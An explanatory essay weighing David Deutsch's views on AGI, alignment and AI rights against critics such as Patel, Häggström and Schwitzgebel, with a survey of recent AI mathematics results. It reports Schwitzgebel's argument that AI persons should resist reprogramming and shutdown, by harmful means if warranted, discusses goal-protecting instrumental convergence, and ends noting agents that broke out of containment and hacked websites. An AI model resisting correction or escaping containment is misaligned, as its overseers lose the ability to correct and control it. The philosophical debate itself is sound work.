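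That is an exaggeration. Patients can't predict their dentist's next idea, but they can be confident it won't be to kill them. This isn't proof, and Deutsch is surely right that no parent has such a proof about a baby. But his claim is also about thoughts, whereas safety depends on actions. If a computer has no connection to the outside world, its engineers can establish quite a lot about what the program on it won't do, whatever it thinks. Deutsch could object that they have imprisoned a person, but he would then be arguing that the guarantee is immoral rather than impossible.

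Deutsch told Naval Ravikant in 2024 that it's impossible to prove anything about AGI without a theory of AGI, which nobody has. By that standard, his own claim about what can't be proved is a conjecture. It's plausible, but an engineer who hopes to prove something about a particular design doesn't have to give up because of it.

### Evolving minds in a simulation

One might try to avoid the specification problem by filling a virtual world with ape-like programs and letting them evolve. Deutsch writes that if this succeeded, it would be the most immoral experiment in history, because nobody knows how to achieve that without creating vast suffering. The simulated people might also get stuck in a culture that never improves.

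Patel asked why the experimenters couldn't simply stop the simulation once its inhabitants became generally intelligent, since, as he understood Deutsch's theory, only a general intelligence can suffer. Deutsch replied that the suffering would start before there was anything to notice. He thinks our ancestors first used creativity to work out the purpose of their elders' actions so that they could copy them, which took nearly all their mental resources. For many generations, real people would have guessed at explanations and suffered but invented nothing. He doesn't think an observer could have identified a moment when the suffering began to matter.

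The history behind this is mostly conjecture, as Deutsch partly admits. He told Cowen that we know very little about the prehistory of ideas because we see only the stone tools. But one doesn't need much confidence in the story to think the experiment would be reckless.

It also creates a problem for Deutsch's 2019 essay, where he shares Turing's supposition that we will know an AGI when we see one. The first people in his simulation would look like animals repeating a routine, so an observer could easily miss them. If behaviour is such a poor guide, his assurance that nobody harms present-day AI has to rest on his view that programs built to meet an objective don't create explanations, though he says he doesn't know how creativity works. He may well be right about Siri, but he has less reason to be sure about more capable systems.

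### Education, mind control and the fun criterion

Deutsch's followers have aimed the argument more directly at alignment researchers. Elliot Temple, who writes about Popper's and Deutsch's ideas, describes "friendly AI", an older name for much the same project as alignment, as an attempt to design an AGI with built-in mind control, so that it is our slave and can't disagree with us. Temple also expects the attempt to fail technically, because any limit on a universal mind that left no workarounds would destroy nearly all its abilities. Deutsch had made a similar point in 2012, writing that anyone building a program whose thinking can't violate predetermined constraints is trying to engineer away creativity.

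An anonymous reader put Temple's remarks to the mathematician Olle Häggström (2022) in the comments on *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*. Häggström replied that the argument would also make slaves of well-raised children, since parents steer their children towards sharing their values. When the reader objected that an aligned AGI wouldn't have its own goals, Häggström answered that any goal you have is automatically your own. He said his own goals came from his genes, upbringing and education, and that he was perfectly happy with them.

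The comparison with children is less damaging to Deutsch than Häggström supposed, because Deutsch does think that much of ordinary upbringing is wrong. He also describes a kind of upbringing he accepts. In the 2012 essay he says that programming an AGI that is already running would be education, and debate, "moral as well as factual". He hopes that AGIs will join our culture and adopt much of what is good in it. He objects to values that an AGI can't reconsider, but nothing in either essay condemns developers who give an AGI some starting values, explain their reasons and let it argue back. Alignment, understood as getting AI systems to follow the values their makers intend, includes both approaches.

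Häggström's point about contentment is harder to answer. Plenty of parents couldn't stop loving their children if they tried, and don't feel enslaved. Why would an AGI be worse off for having a goal it can't drop and never wants to drop? Deutsch's best answer is that whoever chose the goal may have been wrong, and the AGI would then be unable to find out. This is a strong reason not to lock in a love of chess or one generation's politics, but a much weaker reason not to lock in a horror of torture, since most people would gladly accept the risk of never being able to change their minds about torture.

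The 2019 essay, the remarks by Temple that Häggström's reader quoted, and the Effective Altruism Forum post all make arguments that resemble the fun criterion, but none of them mentions it. Deutsch explained the criterion to Patel and then, in answer to the next question, talked about evolving AGIs, without connecting the two. He has written that objectives are ideas like any others, and that creating an AGI is much more like raising a child than like other programming. He told Ravikant that children, like AGIs, are universal, and that they are trying to integrate themselves into our culture. It's reasonable to infer from these statements that an AGI with a locked goal can't meet the fun criterion, because its maker has shielded one of its ideas from all the rest. However, this inference shouldn't be attributed to Deutsch.

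The step also depends on which version of his rule one uses. Under Deutsch's 2000 definition, coercion requires an active conflicting want. A perfectly aligned AGI would have none and would pursue its goal wholeheartedly, so aligning it would be shielding but not coercion. An AGI that longed to stop but couldn't, because alignment had only half worked, would be both shielded and coerced, and would be the most likely to rebel.

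The forum post *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* is by someone persuaded by Deutsch's work, and it borrows many examples from Brett Hall, Ravikant's co-interviewer, whose videos criticise the forecast *AI 2027*. Its view that a real AGI would be "a peer, not a pet", with property rights and freedom from coercion and confinement, is close to Deutsch's. But it also claims that a mind which surpassed us intellectually should surpass us morally, if its reasoning is genuine. That goes beyond Deutsch's 2019 essay, in which he has no doubt that there will be AGI criminals and enemies of civilization.

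### Rights, hardware and votes

Deutsch's alternative to controlling AGIs is to give them full human rights and the same cultural membership as humans. He says they could be very dangerous, exactly as humans are, but that members of an open society have no inherent tendency to violence and that fear is not the main reason they keep their promises. He would use ordinary courts for AGIs that break the law. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had argued that robots are too invulnerable to punish because they can back themselves up. Deutsch answers that a running copy needs hardware, which the original would have to share or buy, so a fine would still punish it. He compares an AGI that copies itself to escape the consequences of a crime to a gangster boss who sends minions to take the fall, which the law already deals with.

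He also thinks that freedom is safer, because "creative beings cannot be enslaved forever". His own history doesn't fit this very well, since in the 2019 essay early human cultures suppress almost all innovation for hundreds of thousands of years. He adds that forcing a mind into one narrow channel makes it worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties, but this ought to make an enslaved AGI a less capable enemy. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), the legal scholar Peter Salib makes a safety case that doesn't depend on Popper. He and Simon Goldstein argue that how very capable AIs treat us will depend significantly on how we treat them, and that current law, under which they are property, probably makes a catastrophe more likely.

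Deutsch argues that an AGI must own the computer it runs on, because otherwise "it's a slave if it doesn't even own its own body". Taking the computer away would be murder, or at least false imprisonment. A company that spent billions creating an AGI would therefore have to give it the computer and hope it wanted to work for the company. Unlike parents, most investors don't accept terms like these, so such rights would probably need the force of law from the start.

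Copying raises the hardest questions about treating AGIs as people. In 2012 Deutsch asked whether two copies that are still executing identical steps are one person or two, whether deleting one of them is murder or a minor assault, and whether billions of AGIs created by a rogue programmer would all get the vote. He left these questions open. In 2024 he told Ravikant that societies will have to modify "one person, one vote" but that this is no big deal, since immigrants, foreign residents and children already have human rights without the vote. Children are a strange example for him, since he has argued for decades that we don't respect their rights.

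He also told Ravikant that there won't be an explosion of copies, because each one has to buy its own hardware. But later in the same interview he guessed that an AGI doesn't need huge computing power, and that he could write one on his current computer if he knew how. If that guess is right, an AGI could copy itself for the price of a home computer, far less than it costs to raise a child, and whoever bought the most machines could decide an election.

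## Where Deutsch and alignment researchers disagree

Many alignment researchers fear that an AGI could think faster than people, copy itself, and become more capable than all of us together. Deutsch believes that AGIs will pose no greater risk than humans. Reuben Adams, who admires Deutsch's books but found this view puzzling, questioned him about it in a 102-minute episode of his podcast *What The Bot* on 12 February 2026. Most of the questions listed in the episode notes on Audible are about whether people could keep up with an AGI and whether its values would come to match ours.

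### Can an AGI far outmatch people?

Deutsch thinks people could keep up with a faster AGI by using the same technology, because every hardware difference between two minds comes down to speed and memory. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that aliens might have brains adapted to understand something beyond quantum mechanics, just as humans can understand quantum mechanics and apes can't. Deutsch told Patel that any specially adapted part of a brain would be another computer. It would communicate with the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals, so an artificial device that computed which signals to send could do the same job. He guesses that a human mind could run in an ape's brain after intricate changes to the neurons, though he thinks the experiment would be highly immoral.

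*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) replies that two universal computers can still differ enormously in what they get done. Deutsch accepts this. He told Patel that some route-planning problems would take anyone longer than the age of the universe to solve. He and his critics disagree instead about how soon people could close a gap in speed, and what might happen before they did.

Patel doubted that anyone can easily expand a brain, and he seems to be right for now. Engineers can add chips to an AGI as soon as they have them, but nobody knows how to add chips to a person's thinking. If an AGI thinks ten times as fast as we do, and we take twenty years to learn how to speed up brains, it will have done two hundred years of thinking by then. A defender of Deutsch can answer that progress is often limited by things other than thinking. Two centuries of thought about a drug won't shorten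 a five-year trial, and other AGIs and billions of people will be working in the meantime. This answer is good for medicine but weaker for hacking or persuasion, where an attacker gets results quickly. Patel also relayed an objection from Tyler Cowen, who thinks free societies may well innovate faster than tyrannies, but that destroying things is far easier than building them, and if he's right, even a short lead could be dangerous.

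Two weeks before the interview came out, Patel published an essay, *Contra David Deutsch on AI*, arguing that the theory of universal explainers can't explain why some animals are smart and some humans are stupid. In the interview, he pointed out that over a fifth of Americans score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey and can't total a bank deposit slip, and that the IQs of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch answered that a difference affecting so many people must be in their software, meaning their ideas. He compared the low scorers to Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. He said the twins' IQs might be similar because adults respond to some trait that the twins share and that no researcher has identified.

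Deutsch's answer about twins is strained, because different families, often in different countries, would all have to react to the same unknown trait in much the same way. But the risk from AGI doesn't depend much on who is right. If Patel is right, better hardware makes some minds far more able than others, and an AGI could have better hardware than any human. If Deutsch is right, knowledge separates a physicist from someone who can't total a deposit slip. A person takes decades to acquire that knowledge, but an AGI that had it could pass it to a copy of itself as quickly as transferring a file.

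Recent mathematics gives a small example of people trying to keep up with AI. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 AI results, including a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to solve many optimisation problems even approximately. The next day, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards that conjecture for as long as he had known her. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and asked OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra to piece together claims scattered across it. This is roughly what Deutsch would predict, since people were using AI to understand what AI had produced, but they were doing so only after the proof was finished. A day is too short to tell us much. It would be more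 informative to measure how long people with the best tools take to master what AI produces, and whether that time is growing.

### Would its values converge on good ones?

A large lead would matter less if the AGI that had it were sure to be decent. But according to the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so intelligence doesn't guarantee decency. Knowing how the world works helps you pursue your goals, but it doesn't determine what they are. The same chemistry is useful to a doctor and to a poisoner. The thesis is only about which combinations are possible, so alignment researchers who expect a catastrophe also need to argue that developers could easily produce a bad combination by accident.

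An AGI would presumably understand human values, but it might not share them. Adams was struck by an analogy from his earlier conversation with Zershaaneh Qureshi, a researcher at 80,000 Hours. A historian of the American South may know everything about why slave owners thought they were justified without being at all tempted to agree. The analogy is sound, but Deutsch could use it too, because the historian rejects the slave owners' arguments for being bad arguments. Deutsch thinks people can find errors in moral ideas by criticism, as they can in physics. He would expect an AGI that studied our morals to keep the good parts and improve on the rest.

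Deutsch agrees with alignment researchers that a clever mind can have terrible values, and in his 2019 essay he expects some AGIs to be criminals. But he doubts that such a mind must keep those values. Alignment researchers usually answer that an agent with a goal has a reason to protect it, because the goal is less likely to be achieved if someone changes it. They call this part of "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals would seek many of the same means. An agent that protected its goal would be breaking the fun criterion deliberately. The philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler challenge this step in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that powerful AIs might not resist having their goals changed. Adams, who interviewed Southan, doesn't fully agree but says the argument made him rethink what it means for an AI to have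 goals. If the three philosophers are right, people would have a better chance of correcting a bad AGI, though they would still have to notice that it was bad.

Adams also asked Deutsch whether an AGI would care about morality at all, and whether moral arguments always change what we do. This seems to be the main point of disagreement. Moral arguments usually appeal to something the listener already values. You can ask a slave owner how he would feel if someone sold his own children, and when this works, it's because he loves them. It's much less clear what you could say to a mind that loves nobody. A follower of Deutsch might reply that such a mind couldn't get far in science, because science needs honesty and openness to criticism, and a mind with those habits would eventually apply them to its morals. This may be partly right, but people are quite good at applying those habits to science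 and not to their morals. Wernher von Braun's engineers were open enough to criticism to build working rockets for Hitler, which slave labourers assembled.

Even if values do converge eventually, convergence may take too long. People argued about slavery for centuries before most countries abolished it, and generations of slaves died in the meantime. An AGI with a lead could likewise do great harm before its values improved.

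If AGIs adopt our culture, as Deutsch hopes, they are more likely to start well. But most children also have an inborn sympathy for other people, which an AGI would lack unless someone supplied it. Researchers could give otherwise similar AI systems different starting values, expose them to the same moral arguments, and see whether their values converge. Convergence would be encouraging, but whatever the result, Deutsch could fairly object that systems that don't create explanations are poor evidence about systems that do.

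### Is choosing a mind's first values coercion?

No mind chooses the values it starts with. An AGI has no wants until its makers give it some, so giving it those first wants doesn't override anything and isn't coercion as Deutsch defined it in 2000. His objection to values that the AGI can't revise later remains.

In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel (2025) thinks some starting values are wrong for other reasons. His main example is Klara, the robot companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Her makers designed her to want nothing more than to look after a girl called Josie, and she finds great satisfaction in doing so. Nobody is worse off because she exists, and several people are better off. Schwitzgebel still calls creating her an atrocity, because she has a humanlike mind and can't value herself as Josie's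 equal.

He calls an AI safe if we can rely on it not to act against human interests, and aligned if its goals match human goals. An AI that is both safe and aligned isn't inclined to reconsider its designers' values or to rebel against oppression. He argues that any AI with humanlike moral standing should be inclined to do these things, and so that no such AI should be both safe and aligned.

The second premise rests on the value of self-respect. Schwitzgebel thinks we should recognise the moral worth of every other person, and that it would be odd to make an exception for ourselves. If you saw a train full of passengers in a mirror and then realised that one of them was you, it would be strange to conclude that this passenger alone didn't deserve your respect. He admits that some of his other support for the premise appeals to intuition, and that a classical utilitarian would probably approve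 of a world full of delighted AI servants.

The mirror argument shows that Klara is mistaken if she thinks she matters less than Josie. But she might know that she matters just as much and still want to devote her life to Josie, as some parents devote theirs to a disabled child. Schwitzgebel answers that full safety and alignment demand much more than devotion. It may be admirable for a soldier to die to save a child, but it would be a mistake to die to save the child's left hand, and a perfectly safe AI would have to make that sacrifice too.

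Schwitzgebel's conclusion is therefore narrower than it first appears. He describes Cam, who has been a custodian in his university's cafeteria since the 1980s, likes the job, and spends his weekends riding a motorcycle through the desert. A robot like Cam would be neither safe nor aligned in Schwitzgebel's sense, since it would quit if conditions got bad enough and wouldn't give up its motorcycle just because someone else wanted it. Most people who worry about AGI would probably be relieved to get such a robot. They would be less happy with Schwitzgebel's view that AI persons should be inclined to resist reprogramming and shutdown, by harmful means if the situation warrants it.

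Steve Petersen, on the other side, argues that if a person can reasonably decide to wash dishes for a living, then a designer can reasonably create an AI that will think it over and gladly make the same decision. Schwitzgebel and his co-author Mara Garza had replied that the human dishwasher had, or should have had, a long childhood in which to explore other values and reject his parents' wishes, and that an AI person should get the same. Deutsch would surely agree with them.

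Deutsch and Schwitzgebel could disagree about a more flexible Klara, who could reconsider her devotion but almost never would. Deutsch's ban on locked values seems to permit her. Schwitzgebel saw that his own argument might not rule her out either, so he requires a tendency to reconsider, not just the ability. He is right to require it, because a designer who makes sure that doubts never arise hardly needs to forbid them. Deutsch's rule therefore needs to cover how a mind got its ideas, as it did for Nozick's experience machine. Schwitzgebel also wants designers to build in self-respect, but Deutsch's principle implies that an AGI should be free to criticise even that.

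One could also argue that Klara would never have existed without these values, and that she is glad to exist. Schwitzgebel answers with the case of two parents who have a child, planning to give it a happy life and then painlessly kill it at nine to save money for other things. They clearly act wrongly. But the child presumably wants to go on living, whereas Klara gets everything she wants, so the case doesn't show that her makers wronged her.

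One of the two solutions Schwitzgebel offers is for developers to avoid building persons and make only systems that they know lack humanlike moral standing. This is hard to do in practice, because he thinks even a century is an optimistic estimate for settling what gives a being that standing and how to detect it. Deutsch instead requires that a person be able to create explanations, which could lead to a different conclusion about a real system. He would not count a chatbot as a person if it could suffer but couldn't create explanations, while on Schwitzgebel's view it might have a claim to rights.

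The other way out is to allow an exception. Schwitzgebel thinks we could reasonably set the rule aside if all of humanity were at risk and the only way to save it were to create one safe and aligned superintelligent AI person. An alignment researcher who expects an unaligned AGI to kill everyone will say that this is more or less our situation. So although no experiment can show whether Klara's makers wronged her, what developers should do depends heavily on the first two questions, how far ahead an AGI could get and whether it would stay bad.

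### What current systems show

In September 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a test for AGI to Deutsch. He asked him to suppose that a future model, GPT-8, solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling Einstein's theory of gravity with quantum theory. The model could also explain how it found the solution and why it had decided to work on that problem, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI ...*. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of an AGI. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations" and that we know people are general intelligences because they tell their story.

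AI has since solved problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge got Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof came with 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the permanent, which is calculated from a square grid of numbers like the determinant but without the minus signs. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an n-by-n grid using only additions and multiplications takes at least about exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) of them, for some constant c. This number eventually outgrows every power of n, since n^k equals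 exp(k log n). Neither company's proof uses the research programme that mathematicians had built to attack this question.

Aaronson also describes a new algorithm for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Its human authors, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, write that its main ideas "were entirely generated by AI". They verified and then simplified these ideas.

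These results refute the view that AI can only rearrange what people already know, but they don't refute Deutsch's 2019 claim that training to an objective can't produce an AGI. People had chosen the conjectures long before, and a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof much as the rules of chess decide whether a position is checkmate. The results do weaken a stronger claim that Deutsch made to Patel in 2022. Patel had asked about systems like AlphaZero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. Deutsch said that an AGI could have the idea that a smartphone would be good to have, but that "no AI could". A new algorithm differs from a smartphone, but it is also a valuable idea that nobody had thought of. Either the systems that find such ideas aren't AGIs, and new and useful knowledge can be created without a person, or they are AGIs, and training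 to an objective can produce one.

Deutsch can still point to the lack of an explanation. After AI solved the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, in July 2026, the mathematician Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Fortune (2026) that he could check the result but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". But a badly explained proof is only weak evidence that a model doesn't understand what it has proved, because many human mathematicians also write badly, and Moshkovitz got useful answers when she questioned Astra.

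Choosing problems is a clearer gap. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, objects to asking what will happen to mathematics, because the question makes mathematicians spectators. He wants them to decide what they want to happen. Aaronson, who published the piece, introduces it as being about deciding what mathematics is interesting, which he presents as a last stronghold for human mathematicians.

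A colleague of Olle Häggström's said that AI can't be creative because no AI has come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, treats this as moving the goalposts. It is also an absurdly high bar, since almost no human has asked a question that good. Deutsch can't be accused of moving the goalposts, because he was already describing an imaginary chess player who declines to play in 2019, and he agreed to Altman's test before any of these proofs appeared. But his version has its own problem. If a model picked a question and explained why, a sceptic could always say that its training had made it pick that one, though by the same reasoning our genes and upbringing make us pick ours.

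No AI has passed Altman's test yet. On 25 November 2026 the Stanford physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who also works at OpenAI, posted an 83-page paper on quantum gravity. *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model helped with several calculations and proofs over some months. The physicist Oppenheim (2026) says in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* that the paper doesn't come close to a quantum theory of gravity. The paper starts from the classical theory and turns its variables into quantum ones, an approach whose original version stalled in the 1980s. The order of the variables matters in quantum theory but not in the classical theory, so different orders give different quantum theories, and nothing guarantees that any of them reduces to Einstein's. Oppenheim still expects AI to solve the problem eventually. Even a successful paper would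 not have met Deutsch's condition unless the model had chosen the problem.

A fairer test might let a system choose its own work and check whether it ever drops a problem it would be rewarded for solving, takes up another, and defends the switch against criticism. Passing would be good evidence that the system is an AGI in Deutsch's sense, but a system that failed could still be dangerous. Agents that Deutsch would not call people have already broken out of containment and worked together to hack websites. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) counts this among the old warnings that have come true.
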